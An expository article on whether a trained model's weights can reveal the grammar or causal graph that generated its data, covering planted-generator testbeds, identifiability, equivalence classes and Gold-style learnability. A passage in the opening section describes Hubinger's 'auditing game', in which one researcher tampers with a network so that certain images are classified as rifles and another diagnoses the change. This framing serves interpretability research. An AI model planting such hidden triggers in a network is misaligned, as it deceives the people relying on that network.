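# Limits on recovering the true grammar or causal graph from a trained model

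## Planted generators and what it means to identify one

Knowledge extraction means trying to learn about the world by examining the inside of a trained machine-learning model. A model that predicts its data well has presumably learned regularities in the process that produced the data, and researchers hope to recover those regularities from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or from its internal activity as it runs. The process that produced the data, called the *generator*, may be a grammar, a causal model, or an automaton, which is a machine that steps between states and emits symbols. For most data of interest, nobody knows the generator, which makes extraction worth attempting but also makes its results hard to check.

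So researchers try extraction out on data whose origin they control. Such an experiment, a *testbed*, runs in three steps:

1. The experimenter writes a generator, such as a grammar with a few dozen rules. This is the *planted* generator.
2. The experimenter samples a large amount of data from it and trains a model on the samples alone. The model never sees the rules.
3. An *extractor*, meaning any procedure, human or automatic, that reads a claim about the generator out of the trained model, produces its claim. The experimenter compares the claim with the planted generator.

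The third step compares the recovered grammar or causal graph with the planted one, which may not be the only one consistent with the data. Two different grammars can produce the same strings with the same probabilities, and two different causal models can produce the same observations. The weights are subject to the same limit because they come from the data and the training procedure. How much this matters depends on the kind of generator and on what counts as "different", so definitions matter more here than usual.

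### Why plant a truth

The motive comes from a proposal usually called *microscope AI*, associated with Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who led OpenAI's Clarity team in 2019. Evan Hubinger described the proposal in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), cautioning that the text was his own interpretation of what Olah believed. The idea was to train a predictive model on a great deal of data, examine it with interpretability tools, and let people use what they find to decide what to do. Many people in AI safety had instead assumed that advanced AI would consist of agents, systems that act in the world directly. Olah's example, as Hubinger reports it, is Google Translate, which gives ordinary users translations; the alternative would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge that the system has implicitly absorbed.

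Hubinger later reduced the idea to two steps in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020): train the predictor while verifying that it isn't performing any optimisation of its own, then use transparency tools to understand what it learned about the data. He expected training powerful predictors to be competitive with other approaches, but left open how competitive the extraction would be. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that current methods allow some versions of microscope AI, depending on the kind of insight wanted, but that most scientists lack the mix of skills needed to use them.

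A surprising rule of biology extracted from a model could be a fact about biology, a quirk of that particular network, or something the extractor made up. Planting a known truth offers a way to find out how often each happens. Hubinger's 2019 post describes a similar exercise, the "auditing game". One researcher tampers with a network, for instance so that it classifies images containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and a second researcher has to diagnose the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the cases the network gets wrong. The planted truth in that game is a change to the network itself, whereas in a testbed for knowledge extraction it is in the process that generated the data, which the network has been exposed to only through its output.

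### Grammars and parse trees

A *context-free grammar* (CFG) is a set of rules, each of which rewrites a single symbol into a sequence of symbols. Here is one with two rules:

S → S S

S → a

Start with S and keep applying rules until no S remains. The symbols that rules can still rewrite (here only S) are *nonterminals*, and the symbols that survive into the finished string (here only a) are *terminals*. This grammar generates a, aa, aaa and so on. A *parse tree* records which rule applied where. The string aaa has two of them:

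```
        S                   S
       / \                 / \
      S   S               S   S
     / \   \             /   / \
    S   S   a           a   S   S
    |   |                   |   |
    a   a                   a   a
```

The left tree groups the string as ((a a) a) and the right tree as (a (a a)). The string alone does not show which tree produced it.

A *probabilistic context-free grammar* (PCFG) adds a probability to each rule, so that the probabilities of all the rules for one nonterminal sum to one. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules it uses, counted each time they are used. If the first rule above has probability 0.25 and the second 0.75, each tree for aaa has probability 0.25² × 0.75³, or about 0.026, because it uses the first rule twice and the second three times. The probability of a string is the sum over its trees, about 0.053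 for aaa, and a learner who sees only strings gets data on this sum but not on the separate trees.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, built the grammar testbed that much later work cites. They wrote a family of synthetic CFGs with nonterminals arranged in levels, where each rule rewrites a symbol into two or three symbols of the next level down. In the harder grammars, every level below the root has only three symbols, which makes the strings locally ambiguous, and a string can run to 729 symbols. They sampled a large corpus and trained GPT-2-type models on it, with each terminal as a token. Before examining the hidden states, they checked that the models' completions obeyed the rules and roughly matched the true probabilities, because a failed extraction from a badly trained model would be little evidence against the extraction method. They then fitted simple linear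 readouts to the hidden states and found that these states encode the nonterminals of the planted tree almost perfectly, although the training data did not include the tree.

Allen-Zhu and Li explain that they picked grammars with a "canonical representation" to get the cleanest result, and they do not claim that their findings cover all CFGs. This choice is sensible for studying how networks parse, but it needs more care in a study of recovery, because the choice of planted grammar can determine how many other grammars also fit the data.

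Researchers still use synthetic PCFGs, largely for the control they give. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) uses them to study which correlations in text a network exploits and how much data it needs. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) criticizes earlier synthetic grammars for giving no quantitative control over the statistics of the strings. It uses layered grammars with random rules so that those statistics can be calculated analytically.

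### Causal graphs, observing and intervening

The second kind of planted generator is a causal model. Its structure is a *directed acyclic graph* (DAG), a set of variables joined by arrows in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. A variable's *parents* are the variables with arrows into it. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (Lattimore and Ong, 2018) uses an example with three yes-or-no variables. Z is whether a child's parents have high socio-economic status, X is whether the child attended preschool, and Y is whether the child graduated from high school. The arrows run from Z to X, from Z to Y and from X to Y.

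A DAG lets the joint distribution break into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents:

P(Z, X, Y) = P(Z) · P(X | Z) · P(Y | X, Z)

In an invented example, half of the children come from high-status homes, and 80% of these attend preschool, against 20% of the rest. Among high-status children, 90% of those who attended graduate and 80% of those who didn't. Among low-status children, the figures are 60% and 50%. Preschool therefore raises the graduation rate by ten percentage points in both groups. But comparing all attenders with all non-attenders gives graduation rates of 84% and 56%. This gap is 28 points rather than ten because most attenders come from high-status homes, whose children are more likely to graduate even without preschool.

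An *intervention* sets a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. The notation, due to Judea Pearl, is do(X = 1). To get the distribution after an intervention, delete the factor for the variable that was set and leave the other factors alone. Here P(X | Z) goes, since family background no longer has any say in who attends, and what remains is

P(Y | do(X = 1)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = 1, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

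With the numbers above, universal preschool gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75% graduating and abolishing preschool gives 65%, which recovers the ten-point difference. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) states the rule more generally. The experimenter may also draw the variable's value at random from any chosen distribution, as in a randomised trial, provided the draw does not depend on the variable's parents and disturbs nothing else.

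A causal graph therefore describes much more than what one would observe. The joint distribution in the preschool example takes seven numbers to specify. Together with the graph, it also determines the results of six interventions on one variable and twelve on two. Lattimore and Ong count thirty further numbers needed to specify those results without the graph. Passive observation may not be enough to determine them. A graph with the arrow between Z and X reversed could reproduce the joint distribution exactly, but would give a graduation rate of 84% under universal preschool.

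In causal testbeds, the experimenter plants a graph and looks for it inside the trained model. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, drew arrows between the positions of a sequence and sampled each symbol according to the symbol at its parent position. They then trained a small two-layer transformer (the network design behind current language models) on these sequences. One block of weights in its first attention layer converged to the planted graph's adjacency matrix, which records which positions are joined by arrows. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, the sensitivity of a trained transformer's output to earlier inputs recovers the true parents of a time series.

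These are real recoveries, but part of the answer was fixed before training began. Nichani and colleagues allow arrows only from earlier positions to later ones, so knowing that an arrow exists is enough to know its direction. Time order does the same in a time series. The preschool data, as a bare table of three columns, have no such ordering.

### Identifiability

Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2012), in *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees*, give a definition precise enough to work with. They were thinking of algorithms that learn parsing models from raw sentences, but nothing in it depends on that. Write θ for the parameters of a model, Θ for the set of all parameters under consideration, and θ₀ for the true ones. An *observation function* φ turns each sentence x into a list of numbers, and it is "the only lens" through which the learner can view the data. If φ reports just the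 first word, the learner can find out how often each word comes first and nothing else. If φ reports the whole sentence, the learner can find out the full distribution of sentences. The average of φ(x) over sentences drawn from θ, written μ(θ), gives the *observed moments*. With infinite data a learner knows μ(θ₀) exactly, and that is all it knows. The candidates it cannot rule out form the set

S(θ₀) = { θ in Θ : μ(θ) = μ(θ₀) }

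For a testbed, let θ be the whole generator, including its rules or arrows and its probabilities, and let φ capture the full data distribution. S(θ₀) is then the *equivalence class* of the planted generator, meaning the set of all generators under consideration that produce the same data distribution. Ideally, this set contains only the planted generator.

An example from Hsu and colleagues shows how infinitely many generators can produce the same distribution of sentences. Each sentence has two words. The generator picks a head word, picks a dependent word with probabilities that depend on the head, and tosses a fair coin to decide which comes first. Suppose the vocabulary is a and b, the pair "head a, dependent b" has probability 0.3, and "head b, dependent a" has probability 0.1. The strings ab and ba then each have probability 0.2. These probabilities would be the same if the two pairs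 had probabilities 0.1 and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, or any other split of 0.4. No number of sentences is therefore enough to determine which word governs which.

Requiring S(θ₀) to have exactly one member is still too strict, for two reasons. The first is that nonterminals can be renamed. Their names never appear in any string, so permuting the names of a PCFG's k nonterminals changes nothing observable. S(θ₀) therefore always has at least k! members, which is over three and a half million for ten nonterminals. An extractor that returns the planted grammar with A and B swapped throughout has made no mistake about the rules, trees or probabilities, and should not be marked down. Clark and Fijalkow (2020), in *Consistent Unsupervised Estimators for Anchored PCFGs*, call two grammars *isomorphic* if they are identical apart from the labels of the nonterminals. The observed variables of a causal graph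 can't be renamed in this way because their names come with the data, so confusing preschool with graduation is an error.

The second reason is that almost every family of models has a few exceptional members. For example, if all the nonterminals of a PCFG emit words with identical probabilities, the rules that combine nonterminals have no effect on the observed data, so any such rules would fit equally well. These exceptions require an exact coincidence and have *measure zero*, meaning that they fill no volume in the space of parameters, just as a line on a dartboard has no area. Parameters chosen at random have probability zero of being among them. Hsu and colleagues therefore call a family *globally identifiable* if S(θ₀) is finite for every θ₀ outside some set of measure zero. They call it *locally identifiable* if every θ₀ outside some set of measure zero has a neighbourhood that contains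 no other member of S(θ₀).

Both allowances require care in a testbed. "Finite" permits more than renaming, since a finite set might contain two grammars that assign different trees. Under the stricter standard that Clark and Fijalkow use, a class of PCFGs is identifiable from strings if any two members with the same string distribution are isomorphic. The measure-zero allowance is harmless when a random process picks the parameters, but experimenters often pick them by hand, with round numbers and deliberate symmetries. Allen-Zhu and Li, for example, mostly give all the rules for a symbol equal probability. Their grammars may still be identifiable, but a theorem about almost all parameters doesn't guarantee it, so someone has to check them separately.

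Whether a generator is identifiable therefore depends on three things: the class of generators under consideration, the data available, and which generators are treated as equivalent. Changing any of these can change the answer. General PCFGs fail the numerical test that Hsu and colleagues ran, while Clark and Fijalkow prove identifiability for a restricted class. The head-and-dependent model cannot be identified from two-word sentences, but it passes the same numerical test with three-word sentences. Two grammars that differ only in the name of a nonterminal count as the same answer only if the equivalence allows renaming.

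## Why a trained model cannot reveal more than its data and its training contain

Two grammars can fit the same data and still differ in more than the names of their nonterminals. Suppose a left-branching grammar has the rules S → S a and S → a, and a right-branching one has the rules S → a S and S → a. If the longer rule has probability 0.25 and the shorter one 0.75 in both, each grammar generates aaa with probability 0.25² × 0.75, about 0.047, and they also agree on every other string. But the left-branching grammar groups aaa as ((a a) a) and the right-branching one groups it as (a (a a)), so renaming nonterminals cannot turn one grammar into the other.

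Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to choose between these two grammars, trains a model on a billion strings from the winner, and hands every weight to an extractor. The extractor will name the right grammar half the time, as it would by guessing. The argument has three steps:

1. The generator affects the weights only through the training data.
2. Two generators in the same equivalence class produce data with the same distribution.
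3. So the trained weights have the same distribution under both generators, and so does the answer of any extractor.

The third step follows from the other two because training computes the weights as a function W = T(D, R), where T is the training procedure, D is the training data, and R is everything random in the run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. R comes from a random number generator that doesn't depend on the grammar, so D and R together have the same distribution under both grammars. So does anything computed from them, including the weights, the model's internal activity, every saved checkpoint, and whatever an extractor concludes from these.

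The left-branching and right-branching grammars are equally likely to produce a given corpus. Training on that corpus with a fixed seed gives the same weights whichever grammar produced it. Two real runs would give different weights because their samples and seeds differ, but those differences give no information about which grammar produced the data.

Research on grammar learning has long recognized this limit. Liang and Klein (2008), in *Analyzing the Errors of Unsupervised Learning*, observe that a learner could not choose between two equally likely parameter settings "even with infinite data or unlimited computation". In their example, which resembles the one above, a PCFG can imitate a simple chain-like process equally well with left-branching or right-branching trees. Clark (2013), in *Learning Trees from Strings*, proves a version without probabilities, in which the learner sees an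 endless list of grammatical strings. Any such list for one grammar is also a list for every other grammar of the same language, so a learner that settles on one of these grammars will be wrong whenever the true grammar is one of the others.

### The ceiling

How often can an extractor be right, then? Suppose the equivalence class has K members, counting grammars that differ only in names as one. Let pᵢ be the probability that the experimenter plants member i, and qᵢ the probability that the extractor names member i. The argument above shows that qᵢ does not depend on which member the experimenter planted. The extractor succeeds when the two coincide, so

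P(correct) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_K q_K

If all K members are equally likely, every pᵢ is 1/K and the sum becomes (q₁ + … + q_K)/K. The q's add up to at most 1, so the success rate is at most 1/K. If the members are not equally likely, replacing each pᵢ with the largest one cannot decrease the sum, so the success rate is at most the largest pᵢ. An extractor can reach this bound without examining the model by always naming the member that experimenters plant most often.

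With K = 2 and the two grammars above, an extractor that answers "left-branching" 90% of the time is right in 90% of the runs with the left-branching grammar and 10% of the runs with the right-branching one. If the experimenter plants each grammar equally often, the average is 50%. Changing how often the extractor answers "left-branching" raises its accuracy on one grammar and lowers it by the same amount on the other, so the average stays at 50%.

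A causal graph with two unrelated pairs of yes-or-no variables, X with Y and U with V, is an example of K = 4. In each pair, an arrow in either direction can fit the observations, so there are four equivalent graphs. If all four are equally likely, no extractor recovers the whole graph more than 25% of the time, although guessing still gets half the arrows right on average. If the experimenter plants the four graphs with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the ceiling rises to 40%. Guessing at random in proportion to those probabilities succeeds only 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 30% of the time.

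K counts only generators that the experimenter might have planted. If we know that every candidate grammar is right-branching, only one of the two grammars above remains possible, so the ceiling is 100%. But Clark points out that infinitely many structurally different grammars can define the same distribution over strings. An experimenter cannot plant infinitely many grammars with equal probability, but the rule about the largest share still holds, and that share can be arbitrarily small.

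### Other routes from the generator to the answer

The argument is valid, so if results on a testbed exceed the ceiling, one of the argument's premises must be false there. The premise easiest to violate by accident is that the generator affects the weights, and hence the answer, only through the training data.

The order of the columns in a data file can determine which way the arrows point in a learned causal graph. *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2022) tested conventional algorithms for finding causal graphs on data from 16 known networks with 8 to 109 variables. One of these algorithms, hill-climbing, starts without any arrows and repeatedly makes the single change that most improves a score. Equivalent graphs get the same score, so the two possible directions of an arrow often tie, and the column order breaks the tie.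 In Hailfinder, a 56-variable network, column order decided the direction of each of the first eight arrows added.

Kitson and Constantinou then sorted the columns so that causes came before their effects, and the search broke every tie correctly. They measured accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false arrows and missed ones. Sorting the columns this way raised F1 by an average of 0.215 over alphabetical order, whereas a hundred times more data raised it by only 0.161. Their scoring treated equivalent graphs as equal, so the gain can't have come from picking the right graph within the equivalence class. Bad early guesses seem to have sent the search towards graphs outside the class. Neural networks may be less sensitive to column order, but an experimenter who exports the columns with causes first has still put information about the planted graph into the file.

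Information about the true structure can also come from names. A human extractor, or one built on a language model, can use the column labels "smoking" and "cancer" to decide which way to point the arrow. A readout fitted to the planted nonterminals, like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, gets part of the answer from the labels it is fitted to. And if experimenters adjust the network or the training settings until the planted grammar comes out, the grammar enters the weights through their choices, even if it does not enter through the data.

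Habits are harder to notice. Suppose an experimenter plants X → Y, where X is 1 half of the time and Y is 1 with probability 0.9 when X is 1 and 0.3 when X is 0. An equivalent generator draws Y first. It makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.6, and then makes X equal to 1 with probability 0.75 when Y is 1 and 0.125 when Y is 0. Both produce the same joint distribution:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
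| X = 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X = 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

But people like round numbers, and hardly any experimenter would choose 0.125. Anyone who works out both sets of probabilities from this table would therefore guess X → Y and would probably be right. In terms of the ceiling, the two generators have very unequal odds. Simulated causal data can contain subtler clues of the same kind.

Researchers on causal graphs call the assumption at stake *likelihood equivalence*. *Causal KL* (2021) calls two DAGs statistically equivalent if each can match any distribution of the other, given suitable parameters. Such parameters always exist for equivalent graphs, but experimenters may not choose them equally often. Heckerman and Geiger (2021), in *Likelihoods and Parameter Priors for Bayesian Networks*, add the assumption of likelihood equivalence, under which data cannot help to choose between such graphs.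 *Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013) explains that this property follows from the definitions when a graph represents only conditional independences, but must be assumed when arrows stand for causes, which is reasonable in many domains. A testbed can make the assumption true by choosing a joint distribution first and then picking at random which equivalent graph to call the planted one.

### Data that separate equivalent generators

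Generators that are equivalent on passive observations or bare strings can produce different data when the training set holds more than those. In the example with X and Y, suppose an experimenter sets X to 1. If the arrow runs from X to Y, then Y is 1 with probability 0.9. If it runs the other way, the intervention doesn't affect Y, and the probability stays at 0.6. Enough samples from this one intervention show which way the arrow runs.

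Brackets in the training data can also distinguish between grammars. A training set that contains ((a a) a) instead of aaa rules out the right-branching grammar. Clark therefore treats learning from trees as a separate problem and restricts the analysis to learners that receive only flat strings.

In both cases the argument still applies to the enlarged data, with a smaller equivalence class. K falls from 2 to 1 in these examples, but some ambiguity may remain in a larger grammar or graph.

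### More data, larger models and more computation

Adding more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the strings have the same distribution under both grammars, however many are sampled. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) notes that fitting by maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the data most probable) can match the observed distribution in the large-sample limit, whatever estimator one uses. All members of the class share that distribution, so matching it more closely doesn't help determine which one produced the data. A larger network changes the training procedure, T, but its weights are still a function of D and R, so the limit holds even with full access to them.

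A more interesting objection is that training takes a lot of computation, and computation can create information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a good case that it does in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They propose a measure called *epiplexity*, roughly the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and argue that a model can learn more structure than the process that generated the data contains.

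One of their experiments shows how. The generating program takes a random table of probabilities for moving between eight symbols, samples a sequence of 512 symbols from it, and hides part of the table. A transformer is given the rest of the table and has to predict the sequence. To do this well, it must estimate the hidden probabilities from the symbols so far. Its final loss indicates that it learned to do so. The generating program contains no such step because it had the whole table. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, whose author can choose the murderer from the start while a reader has to work out who it is from the evidence.

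A model can therefore contain more than its generator, but this doesn't imply that it contains any clue about which of several equivalent generators produced the data. The transformer learned to estimate the hidden probabilities because that helps to predict the data, and it would have been just as likely to learn this from any other program with the same output distribution. The estimation procedure is also a new source of error for extractors, which might find it in the weights and report it as part of the generator.

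Finzi and colleagues also find that, given enough compute, transformers learned more structure from chess games when the final board came before the moves than when it came after them. But the experimenters chose that order, so it carries no information about the generator as long as they use the same order for every generator.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) helps to reconcile the two claims. In information theory, the *data processing inequality* states that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Xu and colleagues find this unhelpful for machine learning. An encrypted message, for example, contains as much information as the plain text in the classical sense, yet decrypting it makes it more useful. They instead measure how much information about a target a restricted set of predictors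 can extract from a signal, which computation can increase. But they also show that this amount is zero whenever the signal and the target are independent. If the experimenter picks a member of an equivalence class at random, the weights are independent of the choice, so no computation on the weights can reveal it. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes more generally that transforming an input can make existing information more usable but cannot create new information.

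Limits on computation can, however, keep recovery below the ceiling. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell from fair coin tosses. The two sources have different distributions, so the 1/K ceiling does not prevent telling them apart, but no practical extractor will be able to do it.

### A bound on the average

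The ceiling applies to accuracy averaged over the candidate grammars, so accuracy on any one grammar can exceed it. Suppose a network organises strings in a left-branching way whenever the data allow it, and an extractor reads this structure off faithfully. If an experimenter plants the left-branching grammar and trains a hundred models with different seeds, the extractor would be right a hundred times. With the right-branching grammar planted instead, the same extractor would be wrong every time, which brings its average accuracy over the two grammars to 50%.

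The hundred successes are therefore weak evidence of what the models learned from the data. The data narrowed the answer to two grammars, and the network's bias determined the choice between them. Repeating the experiment with new seeds, or with more strings from the same grammar, can't reveal the effect of this bias, but training on strings generated from the other grammar can.

A version of the bound holds without any assumption about how likely each member of the class is to be the true one. The probabilities qᵢ add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no larger than 1/K. For every extractor, then, the class has a member that it recovers at most 1/K of the time. A testbed that plants a single grammar may not include that member.

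A bias towards the right answer can still be useful. If most of the generators that people care about are left-branching, or simple in some sense that training favours, an extractor that inherits the bias will be right more often than 1/K, up to the share of the most common generator. But trust in the extractor has to be based on knowing which generators are common. The experimenter sets those odds in a testbed, but researchers have to argue for them when the data is real and the generator is unknown.

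### Other reasons why extraction fails

Many extractions fail for reasons other than this limit. There can be too little training data, the model can fit the data poorly, or the extractor can miss structure that the model contains. These problems can be fixed, but more data of the same kind, a better fit or a better extractor would not distinguish between equivalent generators.

Liang and Klein separated several of these errors. They estimated three kinds of language model from human-annotated newspaper text, treated these models as the truth, and sampled artificial sentences from them. They then tried to recover the models' probabilities from those sentences using expectation-maximisation (EM), a method that improves its guesses about hidden structure step by step. For a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states and emits a word at each, they started EM from a good estimate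 made with the hidden labels. The average error in the recovered probabilities was at most 0.049 with 500 sentences and at most 0.004 with 500,000, and this decrease is a sign that the error came from having too little data.

Poor fit can come from a search that gets stuck. When Liang and Klein started EM from nearly uniform probabilities instead, its accuracy was worse, but the gap narrowed as the data grew. For the PCFG, the gap was still 10% at the end. Poor fit can also come from a model family that doesn't include the truth, as happened with real newspaper text. When Liang and Klein started EM from the annotated trees of that text, the likelihood rose while the accuracy of the trees fell. In a testbed, the experimenter can check for poor fit by comparing the model's probabilities with those of the planted generator.

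In Liang and Klein's models, the parameters are the rule probabilities, so they can be read directly. Neural networks need an extractor, which may be faulty. One way to test an extractor is to choose two generators that are not equivalent and train a model to fit each of them well. If the extractor gives the same answer for both, it is missing a difference that the data contained. If the generators were equivalent, getting the same answer would not be evidence of a faulty extractor.

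## Different grammars for the same set of strings

Each of these three grammars generates the strings a, aa, aaa and so on:

- S → a S, S → a
- S → S a, S → a
- S → S S, S → a

Two grammars are *weakly equivalent* if they generate the same set of strings, so any two of these are weakly equivalent. But they build the strings differently. The first two grammars each give aaa a single tree:

```
  S → a S, S → a          S → S a, S → a

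      S                          S
     / \                        / \
    a   S                      S   a
       / \                    / \
      a   S                  S   a
          |                  |
          a                  a
```

The grammar with S → S S gives aaa the two trees drawn in the first section, in which each a has its own S as its parent. The number of trees grows quickly with the length of the string. A string of ten a's has 4,862 trees under this grammar and one under each of the others.

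The distinction between generating strings and generating trees comes from Noam Chomsky, who introduced the notion of generative capacity in 1963. A grammar's *weak* generative capacity is the set of strings it generates, and its *strong* generative capacity is the set of structures it assigns to them. Structure matters because meaning often depends on it. For example, 9 − 3 − 2 equals 4 when grouped from the left and 8 when grouped from the right. Clark notes that many linguists care mainly about strong generation and regard results about weak generation as largely irrelevant. They can observe which strings people accept and what people take them to mean, but they have little direct evidence about the structures.

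### Same trees, different rules

Two grammars are *structurally equivalent* if they generate the same trees once the names of the nonterminals are erased. Walter, in *Structural Equivalence of Context-Free Grammar Forms Is Decidable*, defines this with brackets. Put a pair of brackets around the right-hand side of every rule, so that S → a S becomes S → (a S), and check whether the two bracketed grammars generate the same strings. For aaa, the three grammars give:

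| Grammar | Bracketed versions of aaa |
|---|---|
| S → a S, S → a | (a(a(a))) |
| S → S a, S → a | (((a)a)a) |
| S → S S, S → a | (((a)(a))(a)) and ((a)((a)(a))) |

No two rows agree, so no two of these grammars are structurally equivalent.

*Strong equivalence* is stricter still. It requires the grammars to be identical up to the names of their nonterminals, which Clark and Fijalkow call isomorphism. (Some writers use "strongly equivalent" more loosely, for any two grammars with the same trees.) The grammar with rules S → a T, S → a, T → a S and T → a builds the same right-branching trees as the grammar with rules S → a S and S → a, except that its labels alternate between S and T. The two grammars are therefore structurally equivalent, but they are not strongly equivalent, because renaming cannot change the number of nonterminals.

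Infinitely many grammars produce these trees, because the cycle of nonterminals can have any length. Even training strings with brackets would not show how many nonterminals the planted grammar has.

### Learning in the limit

In 1967 Mark Gold introduced *identification in the limit*, a definition of what it means to learn a language from examples. The learner receives an endless list of strings, called a *presentation*, which contains every string of the target language at least once and nothing else. After each string the learner names a grammar, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. It succeeds if, from some point on, it keeps naming the same grammar and that grammar generates the target language, even if it can't tell when it has reached that point. It learns a class of languages if it succeeds on every presentation of every language in the class.

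Gold proved that no learner can do this even for the regular languages, which are those a finite automaton can generate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, explain the difficulty using integers instead of strings. Suppose the candidate languages include "all integers from 0 up", "all integers from −1 up", "all integers from −2 up" and so on, as well as "all integers". An adversary lists 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 up". The learner must eventually make this guess, since it may be the true language. The adversary then lists −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 up", then lists −2, and so on forever. Every integer eventually appears, so the true language is "all integers", but the learner has made infinitely many wrong guesses.

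This learner fails to find even the language. A learner that does find it can still miss the grammar, and Clark separates these two standards in a set of four definitions:

| | The guess may keep changing | The guess settles |
|---|---|---|
| Right set of strings | Weak behaviourally correct learning | Weak Gold learning |
| Right grammar, up to renaming | Strong behaviourally correct learning | Strong Gold learning |

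The columns make little difference to strong learning, because a strong learner whose guesses keep changing can only be changing the names of nonterminals.

Clark calls a class of grammars *redundant* if it contains two grammars that generate the same language but are not isomorphic. He proves that no learner can strongly learn a redundant class. Suppose some learner strongly learns two such grammars, G₁ and G₂. Because they generate the same language, any presentation for G₁ is also one for G₂. On such a presentation, the learner's guesses must, from some point on, all be isomorphic to both G₁ and G₂. G₁ and G₂ are then isomorphic to each other, which contradicts the assumption.

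Labelled examples of ungrammatical strings would not help a learner distinguish between grammars that generate the same strings, because those grammars also exclude the same strings. Every non-empty context-free language has infinitely many non-isomorphic grammars, so the class of all CFGs is redundant and no learner can strongly learn it.

### How the order of the strings changes the grammar

A learner can identify the language correctly on every run and still return different grammars. Clark demonstrates this with an algorithm he and Rémi Eyraud published in 2007. The example language consists of strings with some number of a's, then a single c, then the same number of b's: c, acb, aacbb and so on.

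The algorithm creates a nonterminal for every substring of the strings it has seen. From c and acb it creates six: [a], [b], [c], [ac], [cb] and [acb]. It then adds three kinds of rule. Nonterminals for single letters produce those letters, as in [a] → a. Nonterminals for longer substrings split at every possible point, so [acb] becomes either [a][cb] or [ac][b]. If two substrings have appeared in the same surroundings, the nonterminal for each can be rewritten as the nonterminal for the other. Both c and acb have appeared as whole strings, which gives [c] → [acb] and [acb] → [c]. These rules let the grammar put acb wherever c can go, and so produce aacbb, aaacbbb and every longer string of the language.

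If the presentation starts with acb and aacbb instead, the algorithm creates 13 nonterminals, including [aa] and [bb], and again gets the language exactly right, but the two grammars assign different structures to the same string. The grammar built from c and acb can group the five symbols of aacbb in four ways, because each matching a and b can join the middle part in either order. The grammar built from acb and aacbb allows all 14 binary groupings of the five symbols, including ones that put the two a's together.

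The learner changes its grammar only when a new string doesn't fit, so in each case it keeps the grammar it reached after two strings. It is therefore a weak Gold learner but not a strong one. If it rebuilt its grammar after every string, it would keep adding nonterminals forever and would only be behaviourally correct. Two runs on the same planted grammar, with the strings in different orders, could produce different grammars that both generate exactly the right strings.

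### Checking an extracted grammar

When an extractor returns a grammar that is not isomorphic to the planted one, the experimenter will want to know whether the two are at least weakly equivalent, meaning that they generate the same strings. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, Micha Perles and Eli Shamir showed in 1961 that weak equivalence is *undecidable* for context-free grammars, meaning that no algorithm can give a correct answer for every pair.

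A program can compare two grammars by going through all strings in order of length and checking whether each grammar generates them. If only one of the grammars generates some string, the program will eventually find that string, but if both generate exactly the same strings, it will run forever. An experimenter can therefore prove an extracted grammar wrong with a single string, but can't prove it right by testing any finite number of strings.

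The stricter relations are easier to test. To test for isomorphism, a program can try every way of matching the nonterminals of one grammar with those of the other. This search always ends, but the number of matchings grows very fast. Five nonterminals already give 120, and Clark notes that the general problem is as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure. Robert McNaughton and, separately, Marvin Paull and Stephen Unger proved that structural equivalence is also decidable. When brackets are added to the strings to show their trees, the question reduces to comparing two finite automata that read trees, although the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the grammars.

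A testbed can always check whether an extracted grammar has the same rules or the same trees as the planted one, but it can't always check whether the two generate the same strings. This is a problem because the training data contain only strings. One remedy is to require both grammars to come from a class in which weak equivalence (generating the same strings) is decidable, such as the deterministic context-free grammars, whose strings a machine with a stack can parse without guessing.

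### One canonical grammar for each language

A more ambitious remedy is to choose one grammar to represent each language. If a program can compute this *canonical form* from any weakly correct grammar in the class, then adding the program to a weak learner produces a strong learner. For regular languages, the minimal automaton can serve as the canonical form. Clark shows how to compute one for some of the *substitutable* languages, in which any two non-empty substrings that share one context can replace each other in every context. English is not substitutable, because "happy" and "here" can both complete "Max is …", but only "happy" fits in "the … child".

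The first step in building the canonical grammar is to sort the substrings into *congruence classes*, each of which contains all the substrings that occur in exactly the same contexts. In the language of c, acb, aacbb and so on, the strings a and b each have their own class, while c shares a class with acb, aacbb and every other complete string. There are infinitely many other classes, but each can be formed by joining copies of these three. For example, the class of aa is the class of a followed by itself, and the class of ac is the class of a followed by the class of c.

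A class is *prime* if it can't be split into two smaller classes in this way. Here only the classes of a, b and c are prime. Clark proves that in a substitutable language every class splits into primes in exactly one way, as whole numbers do. The canonical grammar has a start symbol S and one nonterminal for each prime, here A, B and C. It includes every rule that rewrites a prime as a sequence of primes, unless part of the sequence could be replaced by a single prime. So it includes C → A C B but not C → A A C B B, because the A C B in the middle can be replaced by C. With S → C and one rule for each letter, the grammar has five rules and gives every string exactly one tree. The strong learner converges on this grammar whichever strings come first.

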